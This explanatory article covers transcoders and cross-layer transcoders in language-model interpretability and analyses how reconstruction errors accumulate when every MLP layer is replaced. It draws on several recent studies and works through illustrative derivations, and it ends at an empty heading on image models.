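# Cross-layer transcoders and the build-up of error when a language model's layers are replaced

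## Why do errors build up when every layer is replaced?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs, and to do this they break the network into parts that a person can understand. One of their tools for language models is the transcoder, a substitute for a single component of the model. It is trained to give nearly the same output as the component while using only a few recognisable units at a time. With a transcoder in every layer, researchers can trace an answer back, unit by unit, to the words of the prompt.

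Each replacement is slightly inaccurate, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so small errors carry forward and can grow. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a tracing method that relies on cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose units write to many layers instead of one. Whether this design helps depends on how the errors build up.

### The residual stream and the MLP

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to each vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

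A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately: in its plainest form it multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, puts each of the resulting numbers, the neurons, through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position just before the MLP of layer $\ell$, and let $M_\ell$ be that MLP, including the rescaling (normalisation) of its input. Leaving attention aside for the moment, the model computes

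$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + M_\ell(x_\ell).$$

MLPs are the hard part of tracing because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, avoids this problem by rewriting a vector inside the model as a sum of a few features, which are units that are each active on few inputs and meant to stand for one recognisable thing. But an autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the model and leaves out the calculation that leads to the next point. Connecting a feature before an MLP with a feature after it still requires going through all the neurons in between, and a connection that holds on one input may fail on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example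 of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that it activates a certain later feature without showing whether English surnames would do the same.

### One transcoder per layer

Their remedy was to imitate the calculation itself, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad T(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

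Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and the function ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder, a column of $W_{dec}$, is the vector that the feature adds to the output, scaled by the activation. There are usually far more features than dimensions in the residual stream. Training minimises

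$$\|M(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on any token. The average number of active features per token goes by the name L0. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser transcoder and, as a rule, a less accurate one. Since the features here write only to the output of the MLP they imitate, this design is a per-layer transcoder.

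Transcoders make tracing considerably easier. The direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same position is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product can be computed from the weights alone, so only the activation depends on the prompt. Transcoder features also turned out to be no harder to understand than those from a sparse autoencoder. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open research model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

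They checked accuracy by swapping in a single transcoder, leaving the rest of the model alone, and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. The damage looks slight by this kind of test. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, patched transcoders into the even smaller Pythia 160M and found that its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of prediction error, rose by 1.2 to 1.5 percent. But a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in training. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), replacing one MLP of the same model raised its loss to that of a version trained on only a quarter of the data. The researchers also wanted to replace the transcoder's features with written descriptions, and they used only one MLP because they expected that doing this to all of them would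 make the model unusable.

### What changes when all the MLPs go

Tracing an answer through the whole model requires a transcoder at every layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the resulting model a replacement model. It runs like the original, except that the transcoders compute each layer's feature activations from the MLP's input, and the reconstruction from the features replaces the MLP's output. Attention runs as usual. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes essentially the same construction.

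Every transcoder is trained on the residual stream of the original model, but in the replacement model, those after the first receive a stream that earlier transcoders have altered. The first layer's transcoder gets the kind of input it was trained on, and its output is slightly wrong. This error enters the residual stream, and because layers only add to the stream, nothing automatically removes it. Attention in the second layer then works on altered vectors, so it may weight the positions differently, and it copies part of the error to other tokens. The second transcoder makes the error it would have made on the original input, plus a further error because its input has changed, and both affect the input to the third.

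A short derivation shows how fast this can go. Let $\tilde{x}_\ell$ be the residual stream of the replacement model, so that $\tilde{x}_{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}_\ell + T_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell)$. Subtract the equation for the original model, then add and subtract $M_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell)$, the output that the original MLP would have given on the altered input:

$$\tilde{x}_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = (\tilde{x}_\ell - x_\ell) + \big[M_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell) - M_\ell(x_\ell)\big] + \big[T_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell) - M_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell)\big].$$

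On the right stand the old deviation, which the residual stream carries along unchanged; the reaction of a perfectly accurate MLP to that deviation; and the transcoder's new error. Suppose that a change in the MLP's input never changes its output by more than $K$ times as much. Write $d_\ell$ for the size of the deviation and $\varepsilon_\ell$ for the size of the new error. Then

$$d_{\ell+1} \le (1+K)\,d_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell.$$

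If $K = 0.3$ and each layer adds a new error of 1 unit, the deviation is at most 1 after one layer, 1.3 × 1 + 1 = 2.3 after two, 3.99 after three, and 6.19 after four. Earlier errors contribute more to this bound because more layers can amplify them. The first layer's error accounts for 2.2 of the 6.19 units, and the fourth layer's for only 1. If every layer adds the same error $\varepsilon$, the bound after $L$ layers is $\varepsilon\,((1+K)^L - 1)/K$, which gives the following values for $\varepsilon = 1$.

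| Layers replaced | K = 0 | K = 0.1 | K = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 35.9 | 218.5 |

If one unit is 1 percent of the length of the residual stream, sixteen layers with $K = 0.1$ allow a deviation of up to 36 percent. With $K = 0.3$, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is too loose to be useful.

The error in a real model may be much smaller than this, because the bound is for the case where every error points in the worst direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so with $K = 0$, sixteen of them typically add up to about 4 units, the square root of 16, rather than 16. An MLP can also shrink a deviation. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer. A deviation that grows at the same rate therefore stays a constant share of the stream.

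Attention, which the derivation leaves out, makes the build-up worse because it also responds to the deviation. A more important problem is that $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the transcoder's error on the altered input, while the error researchers report after training is measured on clean inputs. One can rearrange the derivation to use the clean-input error instead, but then $K$ has to describe how strongly the transcoder responds to a changed input. Training on the original model's activations does not directly limit that response away from those activations.

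### How large the build-up is in practice

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this build-up in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for each layer separately, with the rest of the model intact. Inserting one transcoder at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, averaged over the layers, while inserting all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four single replacements would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, so most of the increase is the sum of the separate effects, and the rest comes from errors acting on one another. This fits the upper rows of the table, where four layers leave little room for amplification, though loss is only an indirect measure of the deviation in the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained these transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas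 standard transcoders are trained to match the output of each MLP.

A second comparison in the same work isolates the effect of altered inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained all four transcoders together, giving each one the original model's clean residual stream. With 32 active features per layer, the transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when tested on these clean inputs. When each transcoder instead received a stream containing the errors of the ones before it, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. Training the transcoders on streams that contained these errors reduced that increase to as little as 0.32, but the increase on clean inputs was then 1.6 to 2.2. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the later transcoders had learned to compensate for the systematic mistakes of the earlier ones. Training can therefore suppress the build-up, but the resulting transcoders no longer simply imitate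 the MLPs they replace.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied per-layer transcoders to a larger network, FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image from random noise in four passes. In the first 19 of its blocks, as its layers are called, text and image have separate residual streams and separate MLPs. *DifFRACT* replaced both MLPs in 16 of these blocks, 32 MLPs in all, and left the network's other 41 blocks unchanged.

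Individually, the transcoders ranged from good to mediocre. Their squared error, as a share of the variance of the MLP's output, ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image stream and from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text stream. Because a small error in each block can compound over 16 blocks and four passes, Mazur and colleagues also generated pictures for 512 prompts with all 32 transcoders in place. They compared the final latents, the compressed form that the program decodes into a picture, with those of the original model. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 would mean that the two point in the same direction, and the mean squared difference was 0.48. The pictures kept their composition and the placement of objects, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

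The errors per block are not enough to calculate the 0.78, because it also depends on how strongly later blocks react to those errors and whether the errors cancel. Each pass also starts from the result of the last, so an early mistake can go through as many as 64 replaced blocks.

The two kinds of measurement can rank methods in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with a much simpler substitute, which keeps only the MLP's most active neurons, sets the rest to zero, and then applies a trained linear correction. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs considerably worse than the transcoders did, but the model built from them came closer to the original's predictions. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the correction was trained to match predictions as well as MLP outputs. The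 result is still consistent with the recursion, because $K$ is a worst case over all directions. An error can be large at the layer where it arises and still not affect the predictions, if it lies in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

### Adding the error back

A replacement model that has drifted from the original is a poor guide to how the original reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, store the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output at every layer and token position, and add that difference to the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

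The correction stops the drift completely. If the residual stream entering a layer matches the original model's, the transcoder's output plus the stored error equals the original MLP's output. The stream leaving the layer therefore matches too, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. The error terms alone ensure this match, even without freezing attention and normalisation. Freezing them makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so a single number can express it.

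In practice only rounding errors remain, but even these can grow as they pass through later computation. Mazur and colleagues built local replacement models for single passes of their four-pass image generator. When they replaced the last pass, the mean squared difference between the resulting final latents and the original model's was 0.00008. When they replaced the first pass and left the other three unmodified, the difference was 0.025, about 300 times as large. They attribute the increase to the later passes amplifying the rounding error.

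An exact match doesn't measure the transcoders' quality, though, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, with the entire MLP output stored as error. The correction makes the error visible to researchers, who draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges are the direct linear effects between them. An error node has outgoing edges because the stored error influences later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error itself, so the node has no incoming edges and researchers can't trace back past it.

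Error nodes sometimes hide the mechanism a graph is meant to show. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the refusal originated. In Mazur and colleagues' graphs for image-stream features, error nodes supplied 30 percent of the input to the feature under study, and other features supplied 46 percent. Part of the 30 percent came from cutting the graphs short to save computation.

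### Three kinds of accumulated error

"Accumulated error" can thus refer to three different quantities, and a change to the transcoders may improve one without improving the others.

| Name | Where it arises | What one measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Replacement model without correction | Distance of its activations or outputs from the original's |
| Lost influence | Attribution graph of one prompt | Share of the influence on the output that leads back to error nodes |
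| Diverging response | Local replacement model after a disturbance | Difference between its reaction and the original's |

The quantity in the recursion is drift. Bushnaq and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues measured it by its effect on the output.

The influence lost to error nodes compounds with each step back from the output. If a fifth of the input to every feature comes from error nodes, 80 percent of the influence is still traceable after one step, 64 percent after two, and 51 percent after three. The loss, which graph scores are designed to measure, therefore depends on the number of steps in a path as well as on the accuracy of the transcoders. A design that shortens the paths can reduce the loss even if each layer's reconstruction stays the same.

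The diverging response matters because researchers test an attribution graph by intervening on the model. For instance, they suppress a feature and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The stored errors are correct only for the undisturbed prompt. Once something changes the residual stream, the transcoders respond differently from the original MLPs, and the error terms, which stay fixed, are no longer correct. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

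Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to measure how far the local replacement model of an 18-layer research model departs from the original. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. The gap widened considerably over further layers. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could be badly wrong, more so with larger sets of features. They suspect that frozen normalisation factors are the cause. The original model rescales the residual stream at every layer, which limits the growth of a disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors fixed.

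## How does a cross-layer transcoder work, and why might it slow the build-up?

A feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads from one layer, but it contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If a model produces the same signal in several successive layers, one CLT feature can represent it in all of them. The feature's contributions to later layers then depend on what it read at its own layer, so errors that enter the stream after that point cannot affect them.

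### From crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

The design grew out of the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) wanted such a tool partly because neighbouring layers may share the work of computing a feature, which they called cross-layer superposition. Every layer adds its result to the same residual stream, so two consecutive layers can behave almost like two halves of one wide layer.

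The other reason is that features persist across layers. In a hypothetical example, two features are in the residual stream at some layer. The MLPs two and three layers later combine them into a third feature, and all three are still present one layer after that. Separate autoencoders for these five layers would need 13 features in total, five for each of the original two and three for the new one, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three.

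A basic crosscoder reads all the layers and reconstructs each one with its own decoder. This makes it awkward for tracing a computation, because a feature may depend on layers after the one it helps to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried versions that respect the order of the layers. In one, each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and reconstructs the stream at that layer and all later ones. In another, which they called a cross-layer transcoder and had tested only in preliminary experiments, each feature reads at a single layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

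In their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared a basic crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss, which suggests that a good deal of structure is repeated across layers. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually before and after it. Their decoder vectors also drifted from layer to layer, even where the features stayed strong, so the model was not just passing them along unchanged. The researchers could not tell from these results whether several layers had built a feature together or one layer had produced it and the next had amplified it.

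They expected crosscoders to simplify tracing. If a feature at layer 10 depends on one that reads at layer 1, a researcher could "hop back" to layer 1 directly, without going through a copy of the same feature at each layer in between. But they warned that the resulting causal account "likely differs from that of the underlying model". They saw the move from neurons to transcoder features, and then to crosscoders, as a series of steps away from the actual network, each of which removes distracting detail but makes the account somewhat less accurate.

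### The encoder, the decoders and the training objective

Ameisen and colleagues developed the preliminary version into the CLT that they used for circuit tracing. As before, $x_\ell$ is the residual stream just before the MLP of layer $\ell$. The features of that layer have the activations

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x_\ell).$$

Here $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix of layer $\ell$. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and otherwise turns it into zero. Up to this point a CLT works like a set of PLTs. The difference is in the reconstruction of the MLP's output:

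$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{j\to\ell}\,z_j.$$

Here $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the CLT's version of the output of layer $\ell$, and the decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{j\to\ell}$ contains the vectors that features reading at layer $j$ write to layer $\ell$. The CLT's output for the third MLP, for example, is the sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. A PLT keeps only the term with $j=\ell$.

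A feature has a different decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so it can point in a different direction in each one, as the drifting crosscoder features did. A CLT therefore needs many more weights than a set of PLTs. The 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has 17 MLPs, since its first layer has none. A set of PLTs for it has 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT has 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153, so each CLT feature takes more compute to train.

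Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together. Let $y_\ell = M_\ell(x_\ell)$ be the true output of the MLP. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_{\ell,i}\|\,z_{\ell,i}\big).$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, summed over all $L$ layers. Implementations usually rescale each layer's inputs and outputs, because the later layers' larger vectors would otherwise dominate the sum. The second part is the sparsity penalty, summed over the $N$ features of each layer. Here $z_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

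Tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first and then levels off at 1. A clearly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant $c$ determines how soon the curve levels off. The penalty multiplies each activation by $\|w_{\ell,i}\|$, the length of the feature's decoder. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing any output by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

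In a CLT, $w_{\ell,i}$ is all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated, or laid end to end, into one long vector. Its length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. A feature that writes vectors of length 1 to four layers has a combined length of 2, whereas adding the four lengths would give 4. Lindsey and colleagues had added the lengths in their crosscoder experiments, but noted that concatenation gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features in the whole model. With concatenation, writing to extra layers also adds little to the sparsity penalty, which favours features that read early.

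The equations for the encoder and decoders have stayed the same since 2025, but researchers are still changing how they enforce sparsity. With JumpReLU and a penalty, they cannot choose the number of active features in advance and may need several training runs to get the number they want. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead fix the number for each token. They multiply each feature's activation by its combined decoder length, rank the features of all layers together by the result, and keep only the highest. On the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, their CLT had a lower reconstruction error with 360 active features per token across all layers than a JumpReLU version had with 452.

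### Training without its own errors

Both the inputs $x_\ell$ and the targets $y_\ell$ come from the original model. In practice, researchers often run that model over a large body of text first, record the inputs and outputs of every MLP, and train the CLT on the recordings. In *CLT-Forge*, a paper on a software library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that the recordings for 300 million tokens of a model with one billion parameters take up about 20 terabytes, or about 4 after compression.

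In joint training, the later layers of a CLT learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones only in a narrow sense. A feature at layer 3 can help correct what features from layers 1 and 2 write to the third MLP's output, because all of these contributions are added together. But during training, the encoder at layer 2 always receives the original model's stream as $x_2$, which never includes the reconstruction $\hat{y}_1$, so the CLT is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors.

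Training on those errors would have a drawback, since it made Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders worse at imitating the MLPs. Without that training, any advantage a CLT has in the replacement model must come from its structure and its accuracy on clean inputs.

### Reasons to expect less build-up

The effect of the structure is visible in the recursion for the deviation between the two models. Let $\tilde{x}_\ell$ again be the residual stream of the replacement model, and let $\Delta z_j$ be the change in the activations at layer $j$ that results from reading $\tilde{x}_j$ instead of $x_j$. Leaving attention aside, the deviation after layer $\ell$ is

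$$\tilde{x}_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = (\tilde{x}_\ell - x_\ell) + (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell) + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{j\to\ell}\,\Delta z_j.$$

The terms on the right are the old deviation, the reconstruction error on clean inputs (which training reduces), and the effect of features that respond differently because their input has changed. For PLTs the last sum has only one term, $j=\ell$, so all the features that write to layer $\ell$ read the most recent stream, which contains all the error built up so far.

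In a CLT, part of the output at layer $\ell$ comes from features that read the stream at earlier layers, where it contained fewer errors. Features at the first layer read a stream that no transcoder has changed, so $\Delta z_1 = 0$, and everything they write, even to the last layer, is exactly what they would have written during training. If first-layer features produced all the output, the last sum would disappear. The errors of the separate layers would then add up without amplifying one another, as in the $K=0$ column of the earlier table.

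Real CLTs lie between this extreme and a set of PLTs, but they use their cross-layer decoders heavily. For two public CLTs, trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the share of each feature's decoder length that goes to layers after the one where it reads. The share was above 0.8 for most features. The exceptions were late-layer features whose encoders closely match a single neuron of the original MLP, and their share was around 0.5.

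Early reading also has a risk. If a feature at layer 5 responds wrongly to an altered stream, it writes the error to layer 5 and all later layers. A PLT feature would write the error only once, and the next transcoder would at least read the stream afresh. So the recursion is a reason to expect less build-up from a CLT, but it doesn't guarantee it.

A CLT may also reconstruct each layer better. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that a transcoder confined to one layer would tend to learn its own version of a feature that earlier layers already have. Because the number of features is fixed, each copy takes the place of another feature the transcoder could have learned. A CLT needs to learn the repeated feature only once, so it can use its other features for rarer signals that would otherwise end up in the reconstruction error.

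The later layers gain most from this sharing. With $N$ features per layer, a PLT can use $N$ features to reconstruct each MLP's output, while a CLT can use up to $17N$ for the seventeenth MLP. Zhuo and colleagues found signs that CLTs make use of this. They allowed 360 active features in total, an average of 10 for each of the model's 36 layers, and let training distribute them. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, ended up with 12 to 14, and the last layer with 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the low figure by noting that features from earlier layers already supply part of the last layers' outputs. The shift made the reconstructions of the last nine layers slightly less accurate than with 10 active features each.

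Setting all the decoders that cross layers to zero turns a CLT into a set of PLTs, so the best CLT with a given number of features can't have a higher training loss than the best set of PLTs under the same penalty. This result applies only to the training objective, which uses only clean inputs, so a lower loss does not ensure that the replacement model drifts less.

### Amplification

The clearest case of a repeated feature is amplification, in which a model strengthens the same signal at layer after layer. This happens because the residual stream's length increases roughly exponentially with depth in many models, including the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues. Normalisation rescales the stream before each MLP and each attention step, so the strength of a signal in the next component's input depends on its share of the stream. A signal that stays the same size therefore gradually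 fades as the stream grows.

In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, the residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent per layer through much of the model. Over 36 layers it becomes 4.9 times as long, so a signal that no later layer added to would fall to about a fifth of its original share of the stream. Later layers have to write more of the signal to keep it usable.

The reason for this growth is less certain. One conjecture, which Ameisen and colleagues repeat, is that it makes room for new information, because a layer can drown out old content with larger new content more easily than it can subtract the old content exactly. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets the growth as a code that gives each layer its depth in the network. It reports that in 16 language models, the learned weights of the normalisation steps change with depth along a largely shared path. The pace of growth can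 also vary within a model. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layers after about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B add much less relative to the size of the stream, except for the last few.

A set of PLTs represents amplification as a chain of similar features, each activating the next. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to ___" to complete, and the PLTs' graph contained a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT's graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

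### An illustration with three layers

A small invented example shows what this replacement gains and loses. Suppose a signal of size 1 enters a model with three layers. Each MLP outputs a copy of its input, which the layer adds to the stream, so the signal doubles at each layer and ends at 8. The three MLP outputs are 1, 2 and 4. The example amplifies the signal far more than a real model would, and it leaves out attention and normalisation.

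If each PLT reproduces 90 percent of what its MLP would output for the signal it receives, the signal grows by a factor of 1.9 per layer. The CLT has a single feature, which reads the signal before the first MLP and writes 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6, which are 90 percent of the true outputs.

| Size of the signal | Original | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
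| After layer 2 | 4 | 3.61 | 3.7 |
| After layer 3 | 8 | 6.86 | 7.3 |

The PLTs end 14 percent short and the CLT 9 percent, although both are equally accurate at each layer on clean inputs. The CLT's three outputs fall short by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.7 in total. The PLTs fall further short because the input to the second layer is already missing the 0.1 lost at the first layer, and the input to the third is missing the combined shortfall of the first two layers.

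Now suppose something adds 1 to the original model's signal after layer 1, raising it from 2 to 3, and both replacements also continue from 3. The original doubles the signal twice, to 12. The PLTs multiply it by 1.9 twice and reach 10.83, about 10 percent short. The CLT feature read the signal before the change, so it still writes 1.8 and 3.6, and the signal ends at 8.4, which is 30 percent short. Removing the link between one layer's output and the next layer's input keeps errors from passing along it, but also prevents the replacement from reproducing the model's real response to the change.

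Adding the errors back, as in a local replacement model, doesn't restore the link. With the stored errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 added, both replacements match the original's value of 8 exactly on the undisturbed input. But if the signal rises by 1 after layer 1, the original ends 4 higher, the PLTs 3.61 higher and the CLT only 1 higher.

The pattern also holds without the exaggerated doubling. If 36 layers each strengthen a signal by 4.5 percent, the rate at which GPT-2 XL's stream grows, and the other assumptions stay the same, the PLTs end 14 percent short and the CLT ends 8 percent short. An extra unit added after the first layer grows to 4.7 units in the original model and 4.0 with the PLTs, but stays at 1 with the CLT.

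As long as the signal after layer 1 is always twice the signal before it in the training data, a feature that reads at layer 1 can predict the later outputs as well as features that read at layers 2 and 3. Both solutions have the same reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty is lower with one active feature than with three.

It can also be hard to tell whether a set of layers forms a chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) distinguishes layers whose contributions add up to build one feature from circuits in which a later layer computes something new from an intermediate result. It proposes a test that counts two layers as separate steps if the earlier one writes in a direction nearly at right angles to the later one's output. In the three-layer example, all the MLPs write in the same direction, so the test would not count them as separate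 steps, even though the second MLP's output depends entirely on what the first added.

The example exaggerates the CLT's weakness because it leaves out features at layers 2 and 3. A trained CLT has features at every layer, and some of them would react to the added signal. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed their 18-layer model, the CLT and the PLTs predicted the direction of the model's response about equally well.

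## How closely does the replaced model follow the original?

The simplest test of a replacement model is to run it without any correction and compare its predictions with the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 18-layer research model. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features in total, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the prompts.

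### Agreement on the next token

How to interpret this figure depends on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding books. They kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. One of them, about students who stay on to work in a lab, ends just before the word "summer".

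The filter removes tokens that almost any model would get right, which makes the test harder. If the original model gives one token a probability of 45 percent and another 40 percent, a drift that moves 3 points from the first to the second changes the top token. A token with a probability of 95 percent would stay on top after a much larger drift, so agreement is probably higher on the easy tokens that the filter excludes. But the test is lenient in comparing only the top token. Two models count as agreeing even if one gives that token 75 percent and the other 30. Because the original was right on every prompt, the replacement model was wrong whenever the two disagreed, which was on half of the prompts.

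Agreement with the original model improved as the CLTs got larger, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. That comparison favours the CLTs in one respect, because each CLT feature takes more compute to train.

A match on only half of the difficult tokens is less surprising given the likely size of the error that enters at each of 17 MLPs. On clean inputs, the same CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with an L0 of 88 over all layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features, an error of 21.7 percent and an L0 of 235, again over all layers. Error figures of this kind are normally shares of the variance, which is a squared quantity. If these figures are too, the typical length of the error is their square root, which is about 34 percent of the typical variation in an MLP's output for the small model and 47 percent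 for Haiku.

The 50 percent figure applies only to the small model. Haiku's higher reconstruction error suggests that its replaced version would drift further from the original, but we can't tell from that error how often the two would have the same top token.

### Response to disturbances

Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original by changing the residual stream at one token position in both models while holding their attention patterns fixed. They tried three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector, which is the direction that feature responds to most strongly; adding a random direction; and altering a feature at an earlier layer, which changes its output. They consider the last kind the most realistic. A random direction may have little effect on either model, while the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

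For each model, they then subtracted the undisturbed activations at every later layer from the disturbed ones. This gives a change $\Delta$ in the original and a change $\tilde\Delta$ in the local replacement model, which they compared by cosine similarity and by normalised squared error. The two measures are related. If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of $\tilde\Delta$ divided by the length of $\Delta$, then

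$$\frac{\|\tilde\Delta-\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

One layer after the disturbance, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the average normalized squared error was about 0.4. These averages fit a response that points about 37 degrees away from the original's and is either the same size ($r = 1$) or only 60% as large ($r = 0.6$). For the largest CLT, the cosine similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of disturbance.

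A replacement that didn't react at all would have a squared error of 1. A reaction in roughly the right direction can have a much larger error if it is too strong. With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 3$, for example, the error is 5.2. This explains how the direction can worsen only gradually over the following layers while the errors in size become, in Ameisen and colleagues' assessment, catastrophic.

The frozen normalisation factors may cause some of the errors in size, as they suspect, but can't explain all of them. The errors were worse for transcoders with more features, even though the factors are frozen regardless of the number of features.

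Larger CLTs matched the original model's next-token prediction more often, but their responses to disturbances were, if anything, slightly less accurate in direction and clearly less accurate in size. Better agreement on undisturbed text is therefore not evidence that a replacement model will respond correctly when a researcher intervenes on it.

Cross-layer transcoders and PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest PLTs the error then grew slightly faster over several layers than in the cross-layer transcoders. To compare squared errors, which depend on the size of the disturbance, Ameisen and colleagues altered features at layer 5 and scaled the changes so that layer 6 always changed by the same proportion of its size.

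Both results fit the difference in structure, because PLTs respond more fully to a disturbance but also to one another's errors. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest that growth is slower in CLTs because their connections across layers allow shorter paths.

Other interventions gave more encouraging results. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the attribution graph in turn and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence assigned by the graphs. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the method of intervention nearly guarantees that direct links will hold. A rank correlation also ignores the absolute size of effects, where the local replacement model is least accurate. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a graph can show which features most affect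 a later feature but give the wrong sizes for those effects.

### Image models

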